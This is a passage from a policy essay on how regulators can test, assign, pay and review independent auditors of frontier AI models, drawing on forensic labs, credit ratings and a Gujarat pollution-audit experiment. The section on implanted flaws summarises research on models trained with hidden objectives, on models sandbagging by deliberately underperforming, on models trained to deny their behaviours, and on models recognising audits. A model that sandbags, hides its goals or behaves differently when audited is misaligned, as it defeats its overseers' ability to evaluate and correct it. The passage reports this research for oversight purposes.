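where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k defects out of ten. With the detection rates used above, a competent auditor passes 88 per cent of the time and a poor one 5 per cent.

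| Pass mark | Competent auditor (finds 80%) passes | Poor auditor (finds 40%) passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 97% | 17% |
| 7 of 10 | 88% | 5% |
| 8 of 10 | 68% | 1% |
| 13 of 20 | 97% | 2% |

If half of all auditors are competent, a score of seven or more raises the probability that an auditor is competent from 50 to 94 per cent, and a lower score reduces it to 11 per cent. The witnessed audit in the earlier example raised it only to 56 per cent, because the assessor did not know which flaws existed. The table also shows that a longer test reduces both kinds of error, while a higher pass mark on a test of the same length reduces one and increases the other.

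An auditor could find all ten defects by declaring every model defective, so the examiner also has to include sound models. Suppose it adds ten and allows at most two false alarms. A competent auditor that wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound models would pass both parts of the test 82 per cent of the time. An auditor that flags 80 per cent of all models at random would find enough defects as often as the competent one, but would almost never stay within the limit on false alarms.

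*EnvOS* (2026), a study of automatic checks on AI software, recommends counting four results separately: the checker catches the planted fault, misses it, reaches no clear verdict, or rejects a sound case. An auditor that says it lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion has not found the defect, but it does less harm than one that certifies the model as safe.

Short tests leave much uncertainty about an auditor's quality. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor examined 12 programming tasks, each in a sound version and a version with a planted defect. On its first attempts, it found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate ran from 55 to 95 per cent, so the auditor might be excellent or might find little more than half of all defects.

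The examiner can also make mistakes. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a test of software that should remove secrets from its records. An early draft reported a perfect score, but the two scenarios behind that score contained no secrets. In the one scenario that contained secrets, the software failed every time. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official marking programs for 82 tasks in a test of AI systems and confirmed that 27 of them accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Before a regulator dismisses an auditor over a test result, someone else should check that the planted defect was present and that the auditor could have found it with the access it had.

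### Hiding the test among routine work

Like a witnessed audit, an announced test measures an auditor's ability rather than its usual performance. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that, where feasible, examiners should mix test cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases are tests. Comparing results from announced and hidden tests can also help a regulator separate type from effort. If an auditor finds 80 per cent of defects in announced tests but 50 per cent in equally difficult hidden ones, it probably has the skill but doesn't always use it.

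A forensic laboratory can hide a test in an examiner's normal caseload and guard against bias at the same time. For example, its manager might add a pair of fingerprints from a known person and leave out the police report that would hint at the answer.

Such a test is easier to hide in a laboratory than in an AI audit. A fingerprint comparison is a small task, and the examiner does not have to meet anyone involved in the case. An AI audit lasts for weeks and involves conversations with the developer's staff. Even at AAL-1, ten complete fake audits would cost at least $3 million. Planting several defects for the auditor to find during a real audit would cost less, but it requires the developer's help. A developer that wanted to keep its auditor could warn it about the defects, and the developer would have to remove them all before release.

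The planted case also has to look real. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied a related problem, that a model might recognise when it is being audited. It measured how hard it was to tell records of automated audits from records of real use. Giving the auditing software instructions, tools and code from real deployments raised the average score from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. To deceive a human auditor, an examiner would probably need similar material, most of which belongs to developers.

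Who designs the test also matters. In one trial in *EnvOS*, the people who specified the cases could not see the system's earlier results, but the system's own developers then built the cases, so the study doesn't count the trial as fully blind. For the same reason, Kalkar and colleagues want accredited outside providers to run proficiency tests under ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard for organisations that run such tests.

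An auditor can score well on a proficiency test even if its method is unsound. For example, it might administer a set of questions about biological weapons without error, even though the questions can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Forensic scientists use separate "scientific foundation reviews" to examine whether a method works and under what conditions. Kalkar and colleagues want similar studies of AI evaluation methods.

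### Experiments with implanted flaws

AI researchers have begun to test auditing methods on models that they have deliberately given a hidden flaw. In an early example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three of the teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the team that could only query the model failed, while access to the model's weights and training data led to success.

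Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers can't give the same people the same puzzle twice. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the puzzle to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent solved it in 13 per cent of attempts, partly because it tended to stick to its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

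Another experiment looked at sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a "red team" of three or four people prepared the models, and a "blue team" of the same size tried to identify the ones that were sandbagging. To win outright, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for every sandbagging model and at no more than 50 per cent for any honest one. It also had to support each accusation with reasonably clear evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues report that queries alone were not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

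*AuditBench* is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of one language model 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of praising only Anthropic's researchers. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, which made 56 models.

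An AI agent investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was correct in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many unfinished texts for the target to complete, which sometimes revealed what the target had learned. One method of altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the rate to 22.3 per cent, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

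The agent faced no penalty for wrong guesses, so these rates are more flattering than scores under the sandbagging rule, which penalises false accusations. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so newer agents may do better.

The two largest experiments seem to conflict on whether more access helps auditors. In one, access to weights and training data helped people find the hidden objective, but in *AuditBench*, tools that examined a model's internals did worse than the best tools that only sent it text. One explanation is that internal data is useful only to an auditor that can interpret it. Even a simple tool can go unused. Agents that could ask for text completions never did so in two-thirds of their attempts. A designation body therefore learns little from a list of an applicant's tools about how many flaws the applicant would find.

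### When auditors train for the test

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually implant a flaw by training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples, and this can leave recognisable traces in a small part of the model. A flaw that develops gradually during the main training may be spread more widely through the model. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate at finding hidden behaviours was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, although the behaviours were the same. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of attempts on the easiest models. On the hardest, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

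An auditor could therefore learn to recognise the defects examiners plant without getting better at finding natural ones. Suppose a poor auditor has studied old tests and is certain to recognise four of the ten planted defects. It still finds only 40 per cent of the others, but its chance of passing rises from 5 to 46 per cent, or to 100 per cent if it recognises seven.

An auditor can also specialise too narrowly without trying to cheat. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on one kind of lie. The detectors scored 0.99 on new examples of that kind but averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing on one of those other kinds. Extra training data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors learned more details that mattered only for the kind they were trained on.

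Examiners can reduce the problem by retiring old cases, using several methods to implant flaws and keeping some of those methods secret. They can also use natural flaws that another team has found in a real model, if the developer hasn't published them. Such flaws are more realistic, but they may be the ones that were easiest to find. A pass is best treated as evidence only about the kinds of flaw in the test.

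### Reviewing finished audits

Reviewers can also examine completed audits. In US financial auditing, PCAOB inspectors look at parts of selected audits to see whether the auditor did enough work to support its opinion. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for IVOs, in which the designation body would review some engagements chosen at random, some with especially serious consequences and some that had attracted credible complaints.

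Random selection matters because it prevents auditors from predicting which jobs reviewers will choose. In the earlier example, thorough work cost an auditor an extra $300,000 and its designation was worth $2 million, so to deter carelessness, a careless audit must raise the risk of losing the designation by at least 15 percentage points. If reviewers recognise 75 per cent of careless audits and never mistake a thorough audit for a careless one, they need to review at least one audit in five. This assumes that the designation body withdraws the designation after reviewers find one careless audit.

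Reviewers who choose the riskiest audits will find more problems per review, but their results can mislead the public about the profession as a whole. Suppose 20 of an industry's 100 audits each year are risky. If 40 per cent of the risky audits and 10 per cent of the others are deficient, the overall deficiency rate is 16 per cent. But reviewers who examine 15 risky audits and five others can expect to find a rate of about 33 per cent. A regulator should publish the results from a random sample separately, and use only those to track the profession's quality over time.

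A deficient audit can still reach the right conclusion, as when an auditor skips half of its tests on a model that happens to be safe. Even an auditor that runs every test may miss a flaw that nobody knew how to find. Inspectors who read an auditor's files can learn more about its effort than about its skill. In the water-utility case, the files might show whether the staff planned to test the criminals' technique but dropped the test near the deadline.

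Auditors may respond to inspections by improving their files more than their audits. If the share of audits found deficient falls from 30 to 20 per cent, the cause might be better testing, tidier paperwork or an easier sample. To tell these apart, a regulator needs a measure that inspectors don't control, such as how often serious flaws come to light after a clean report. It could compare auditors inspected in the first year with those inspected later on this measure, as long as it chose the order of inspection at random.

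Kalkar and colleagues propose three grades for each review: accepted, accepted with specified corrections, and materially deficient. The auditor would get a deadline to correct minor problems. If its conclusions lacked support, it would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. With only pass or fail, reviewers would have to either treat a missing document like a missing test or overlook both. Three grades also let the designation body see whether an auditor's problems are becoming more serious. But reviewers have to apply the grades consistently, or an auditor's record will depend on who reviewed its work.

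Repeating an audit is more expensive than reading its files, but a second team may find flaws that the first missed. A regulator might repeat a small random sample of audits, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did. The second team should not know what the first concluded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) took this precaution when checking four automatic evaluators. Human reviewers saw the full record of each task, but not the AI model's name or the evaluators' verdicts. The paper also kept the reviewers' original judgements separate from the final agreed ones, so that readers could see how often they had differed.

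Agreement between two auditors can look impressive when it is mostly chance. If each flags 10 per cent of models at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of them, nearly always because neither flagged the model. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance).

If the two auditors agree on 90 per cent of models, kappa is only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the auditors are right, because both may miss the same problems.

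### Several auditors with the same tools

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, examine how much a second opinion is worth when auditors rely on the same AI models, tools or infrastructure. Let m be the probability that each of two auditors misses a flaw, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

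Two competent auditors that each miss 20 per cent of flaws will together miss 4 per cent if their misses are unrelated. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, they will together miss 12 per cent. If ρ is 1, they miss the same flaws, and the second auditor adds nothing.

For a larger group of n auditors, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to calculate how many independent auditors would provide as much information:

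effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.5 between auditors, three auditors are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. The total never exceeds two, however many the regulator hires. At a correlation of 0.1, ten auditors are worth just over five.

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 among them. The judges scored the output of AI models, not audits, so the correlation among auditors could be higher or lower. Still, the result suggests that auditors can't make their opinions independent just by buying AI tools from different companies.

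Shared tools also limit what extra auditors can catch. If an AI tool never recognises 5 per cent of flaws, every auditor that relies entirely on it will miss them. People who work separately can also make the same mistakes, because some cases are difficult for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an older experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

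Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare two ways of making an audit more independent. In their model, an outside firm that uses the developer's own family of AI models would find and report 8.9 per cent of the flaws the developer had missed, in the least favourable category of flaw. An internal team with different tools would report 51.6 per cent, even though it answers to the developer. Both figures depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose rather than measured, including a 60 per cent chance that an internal team reports what it finds. A more cautious assumption about the tools reduces the second figure to 30.6 per cent. The calculation mainly shows that a regulator should check what tools an auditor uses as well as who pays it.

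A regulator can directly measure the overlap in what auditors miss by giving them the same planted defects. Suppose its main auditor finds 80 of 100 defects, and it has to choose between two firms for second opinions. The first firm also finds 80, but misses 12 of the 20 defects that the main auditor missed. The second firm finds only 70, but misses just six of those 20. The regulator should therefore choose the second firm for this job, despite its lower score, because that would leave six defects undetected instead of 12.

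## Who appoints and pays the auditor

A regulator can use test scores to choose a better auditor only if it has a say in the appointment. At present, the developer usually chooses the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues describe two arrangements, in which a developer either invites evaluators who have their own funding or hires and pays evaluators itself. In both cases the developer sets the terms.

### How company choice favours lenient auditors

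Suppose half of all auditors are strict and half are lenient. All report what they believe, but the strict ones want more evidence before they call a model safe. A strict auditor's report delays the launch in 40 per cent of audits, and a lenient one's in 10 per cent. Developers keep their auditor after a favourable report. After a delay, they keep it half the time and otherwise replace it with a firm picked at random.

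A strict auditor then keeps a client for five audits on average, and a lenient one for 20. In the long run, lenient auditors do 80 per cent of audits, even though nobody lied and no developer sought a lenient firm. Each developer may sincerely have thought the auditor it dropped was unreasonable. In Kartik and colleagues' model, repeated replacement eventually gives the principal a good agent, but here the developer does the replacing, so the same process works against the public.

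Strict auditors may also give in to the pressure to stay on good terms with developers. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, as saying evaluators have told her they are careful because they want developers "to let us back in".

A developer can also shop for an opinion by privately consulting several auditors and publishing only the most favourable report. Suppose an honest auditor wrongly passes an unsafe model 20 per cent of the time. If a developer consults three such auditors and their errors are independent, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will pass the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Those terms would have to make developers disclose every auditor they consulted, including any they dropped before the audit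 was finished.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage-backed securities they created. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market.

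Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* that published ratings can be inflated even if every agency is honest. In their model, agencies make unbiased errors and the seller publishes the best rating. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, so the seller gains more by shopping for ratings. Frontier models are harder to assess than most securities, so honest auditors will probably disagree about them often.

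The evidence from practice is mixed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if sellers had hidden less favourable opinions. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the reverse for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans and bonds divided into slices by risk. CDOs rated by both leading agencies defaulted more often than those rated by one. The paper suggests that the agencies were catering to sellers by relaxing their judgements to match a more lenient competitor.

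Griffin and Tang (2012) give more direct evidence of lax judgement in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* Among 916 CDOs, they found that a leading agency often gave the AAA rating to a larger share of a CDO than its own main model supported. The CDOs whose AAA share most exceeded the model's figure later had the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for the next grade down.

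If developers have to disclose every auditor they consult, they can't shop for a favourable opinion and hide the unfavourable ones. But disclosure doesn't stop catering, in which an auditor softens its opinion to avoid losing the client, because there is no second opinion to disclose. To prevent catering, someone other than the developer has to decide whether the auditor gets its next job.

### Why reputation did not restrain the agencies

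The agencies had long argued that they would not risk their reputations for one client. As DeAngelo argued about auditors, that depends on how much other business a firm could lose. Let V be the value of keeping a client, X the value of the auditor's other business, and q the chance that people discover a softened report. Suppose that an honest report loses the client, and that discovery would cost the auditor everything. Honesty then pays if

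X ≥ (1 − q)(X + V), or X ≥ V × (1 − q) / q.

The auditor's other business has to be worth at least nine times as much as the client if the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, but only 2.3 times as much if the chance is 30 per cent.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) reach a similar conclusion in *Rating the raters*, using a model in which an agency's reputation changes over time. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When rating those products becomes its main source of income, an agency with a good enough reputation will sometimes be too lax, because it has reputation to spare.

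More competition among auditors may not make them less lenient. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that when a third agency, Fitch, won a larger share of the market for corporate bond ratings, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation when it expects to earn less from it. Subsidies for new AI auditors would relieve the shortage but might make leniency worse if developers could still choose their auditors.

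### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator.

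Under this system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. If every compliant plant got a clean report, that report raised the probability that a plant was within the limit only from 41 to 44 per cent, so the regulator learned almost nothing from it.

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, and the rest continued to choose their own auditors. The new system changed several things at once:

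- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant did not pay it;
- a separate team returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated about a fifth of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to those of the second team earned more.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. If the same reduction applied to the particulate figures above, a clean report would raise the probability of compliance from 41 to about 80 per cent.

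Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This modest average reduction came mainly from the heaviest polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it had accurate reports. The audits therefore improved the plants' behaviour only because a regulator was ready to act on the results.

Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully on the plants the researchers had assigned them to. This suggests that the new system worked mostly by changing incentives rather than by selecting more honest auditors. A regulator that had dismissed every auditor who reported false readings might have lost people who could do accurate work under better terms.

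### What the experiment leaves open

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if plants could still have paid auditors privately for a favourable reading. Repeat measurements might have been enough on their own, even with plants choosing their auditors. The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, but comparing the two years can't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors had more experience of the new system and of the second team's visits.

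AI audits also differ from emissions tests in ways that affect each part. A pollution auditor measures a concentration and compares it with a legal limit, but an AI auditor often has to decide what to measure, and two careful teams may disagree because they tried different attacks. A difference between their reports is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty than a difference between two readings from the same chimney. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign them easily at random, and their visits did not require access to a company's most valuable secrets.

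Paying for repeat audits would be easier than finding qualified teams to do them. The FRONTIER AI Act might require 14 audits a year, and repeating a fifth of them would add about three, each needing another qualified team. At $1 million each, roughly the lowest price of an audit that includes internal records, the repeat audits would be a minor expense for the industry.

A bonus for accuracy requires a correct answer to check the auditor's findings against, and planted flaws could provide one. Suppose an examiner plants ten flaws during an audit, and an auditor would find eight by working thoroughly but only four by working carelessly. If thorough work costs the auditor an extra $300,000, a bonus of at least $75,000 for each planted flaw found would cover that extra cost. The examiner would also have to penalise false alarms, as in a proficiency test.

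### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would offer the same. Both companies also signed an accord at the White House that month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe the accord as voluntary self-regulation. The companies still choose their own evaluators, so the pledge may lead to more audits without making auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

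Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both firms say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It is paying Accenture directly but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

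Accenture has a lot of other business to lose, so by the calculation above it has a strong reason to protect its reputation. But it has also spent $1 billion on a new service and will want clients for it, and there are only a few frontier developers. It would depend less on Anthropic if it had several of them as clients. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will work with other developers.

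KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, by contrast, relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and free computing credit. METR therefore would not lose a fee over an unwelcome report, but it could lose access. Critics have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors, and a different method of payment would not remove those ties.

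On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". More than 200 people eventually signed it. The Straits Times lists its minimum conditions:

- frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator;
- the evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them;
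- no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so whether it meets the second condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic. An auditor could meet all three conditions and still have a reason to be lenient. A flat fee doesn't formally depend on the findings, but if the developer decides each year whether to renew the contract, the renewal may. The signatories also want developers to use several evaluators and let those evaluators control their own reports. A lenient report would then be easier to notice, because others would have examined the same company.

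### Who controls publication

An auditor's independence does little for the public if the developer controls what the auditor publishes. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, and on 15 October it announced three levels of access.

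| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as level 2 | METR |

Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can redact information only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But regulators appoint those examiners, while Anthropic itself decides whom to admit and at what level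 of access.

In an earlier project, which Anthropic says is separate from this scheme, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

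ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to speed up too. That may be true, but a developer that wanted to hide bad news could give the same reason. A regulator with the right to read the full report could tell which explanation was correct without publishing anything.

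METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic repeatedly. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated how much its progress was accelerating.

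Anthropic gave METR more access after the criticism in May, although the simple account, in which auditors are lenient to win repeat business, predicts the opposite. This is some evidence of Anthropic's integrity, because a developer with more to hide would have had more reason to find another reviewer. However, Anthropic may gain credibility from tolerating a well-known critic, as long as the criticism does it little harm. Findings from METR that threatened to delay a valuable release would be a harder test.

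### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay for audits without choosing the auditor. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it. The administrator would sit within the designation body but have its own governance that excludes both companies and IVOs.

A law would require companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance, scaled to the number of their models and the complexity of the assessments. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees. This is modeled on the PCAOB, which charges public companies and broker-dealers an "accounting support fee" under a budget overseen by the SEC, and can take legal action against those that don't pay. But that fee funds the PCAOB itself, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the example shows that a compulsory levy can work but not that an administrator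 can assign auditors well.

Voluntary funds protect an auditor's independence less well than compulsory ones. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board depends on the company for further funding. Seven frontier developers could easily afford 14 audits at $1 million each, but if one of them contributed a third of a voluntary fund, it could threaten to leave when it disliked a report. Requiring developers to pay in advance, and keeping a reserve, removes most of that leverage.

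For each audit, qualified IVOs would submit plans describing their methods, staff and the evidence they needed. An allocation committee would first reject technically inadequate plans and then compare the costs of the rest. It would also consider past quality reviews and use rotation or open competition to avoid favouring firms that already had work. A company could object to an auditor over a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but could not choose one itself.

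The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the IVO finished collecting data and when it submitted its final report. An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This avoids rewarding leniency or padded reports, but an auditor that follows its plan without much curiosity would then earn as much as one that finds a subtle flaw. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat dealt with this problem. A bonus for finding planted flaws could do the same here, though it would need an exception to Kalkar and colleagues' rule.

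The reserve for second opinions would also pay for repeat audits and for investigations after an incident. Neither the companies nor the original auditor could block them. In the water-utility case, the regulator could use the reserve to pay a second team to examine the safeguards immediately. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can similarly require an independent review of a firm and choose the reviewer, at the firm's expense.

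Most of the institutions this plan needs do not exist yet. Sending companies' fees through a fund will change little if the companies still choose their auditors, because an auditor has to please whoever decides on its next job.

### The case for letting companies choose

Developers know more than most regulators about which evaluators can test a frontier model. A company that wants to find flaws in its models will choose a good evaluator, while a badly informed regulator might assign it a worse one. Suppose three qualified firms find 90, 70 and 50 per cent of serious flaws. A careful developer would pick the first firm and a careless one would pick the last. If a regulator assigned firms at random, they would find 70 per cent of serious flaws on average. This would protect the public better from the careless developer but waste the careful one's knowledge. If the regulator identified the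 best firm half the time and otherwise chose at random, the average would be 80 per cent.

Speed is another reason. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker suggesting that leading developers release a model about every two months. If a committee took six weeks to compare bids to audit each one, the auditor would have little time left to test it. Developers can also share secrets more safely with people they have already vetted, though an official body could do the vetting.

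Compulsory audits may also reduce cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Staff may tell an invited evaluator more, but the developers that most need an audit probably won't invite one.

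*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares how nine high-risk industries divide auditing between public and private bodies. Auditors that companies select tend to be flexible but lenient, because they want to be selected again. Auditors that a public body appoints have more reason to produce good work, but appointing them can be slow. Public bodies tend to be more involved in industries where the possible harm is severe and uncertain, safety is costly to verify and the information is sensitive. The comparison doesn't measure whether this involvement made audits better.

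For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. In their proposal, private auditors under public oversight could examine company governance and security, and run tests that only send queries to the model. Companies would then choose their auditors only where a lenient audit does the least damage, but public bodies might need hundreds of staff to do their part.

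### Random assignment, appointment, rotation and longer terms

The main alternatives to company choice prevent different kinds of pressure, and a regulator can combine them.

| Rule | What it prevents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A developer and an auditor arranging the job between them | Ignores which auditor suits the job, and needs several qualified firms |
| Appointment by a regulator | A developer rewarding leniency with repeat business | Depends on the regulator's knowledge and honesty |
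| Compulsory rotation | Auditor and developer growing too close | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems |
| Multi-year term | A developer dropping an auditor straight after an unwelcome report | A poor auditor stays longer |

Random assignment is the hardest method for a developer or a biased official to manipulate, but when only two firms are qualified, a developer already knows it will get one of them. With so few firms, a regulator with reliable test scores would usually do better to appoint the auditor itself. Random selection is more useful for choosing which audits a second team repeats.

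How long an auditor should serve depends on how quickly it learns a developer's systems and how quickly it becomes reluctant to criticise the developer. For example, a new auditor might find 60 per cent of serious flaws in its first year and 80 per cent in each later year, but become less willing to report them as it grows closer to the developer.

| Year with the same developer | Flaws discovered | Share of these reported | Flaws reported | Average if the term ends that year |
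|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 72% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 56% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 48% | 59.4% |

In this example, terms of two or three years are best, and one-year terms are worse than five-year terms. If auditors kept reporting 95 per cent of the flaws they discovered, longer terms would always be better. They are more likely to do so if the regulator decides on renewal, because they then cannot lose the contract by criticising the developer. They might still become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day, or hope for a job with the developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

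A multi-year term also helps when the developer chooses the auditor. An auditor on a yearly contract can lose its next job over any unwelcome report, but on a three-year contract that the developer can't end early, only reports near the end carry that risk. The developer might still choose a lenient firm at the start, so a longer term protects good auditors but doesn't make the developer more likely to choose one. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have a version of this protection, because the trustees of the trust behind the board must agree before anyone ends a member's contract.

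Terms of two or three years would also answer much of the objection about speed. If a fund assigned an auditor to a developer rather than to each model, the auditor would already have clearance and know the systems when a new model was ready. The developer could still invite other evaluators, as Anthropic has invited METR, but could not use their reports in place of the official one.

In the water-utility case, the regulator should find out how the auditor got the job. If the developer had recently dropped a firm that wanted to test the criminals' technique, the developer would bear much of the blame for the failed audit. Replacing the auditor would then do little good if the developer could choose the next one.

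## Penalties that leave the retention decision free

Even where a developer chooses its own auditor, a regulator can punish a poor audit without replacing the auditor. It could fine the auditor, withhold part of its fee or order it to repeat the work at its own expense. If such penalties are enough to make auditors work hard, the regulator can decide whether to keep each one based only on how well it expects that auditor to perform in future. Economists often credit Jan Tinbergen with the rule that a policymaker needs at least as many instruments as aims, and a fine gives the regulator a second instrument besides renewal.

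### Fining an auditor worth keeping

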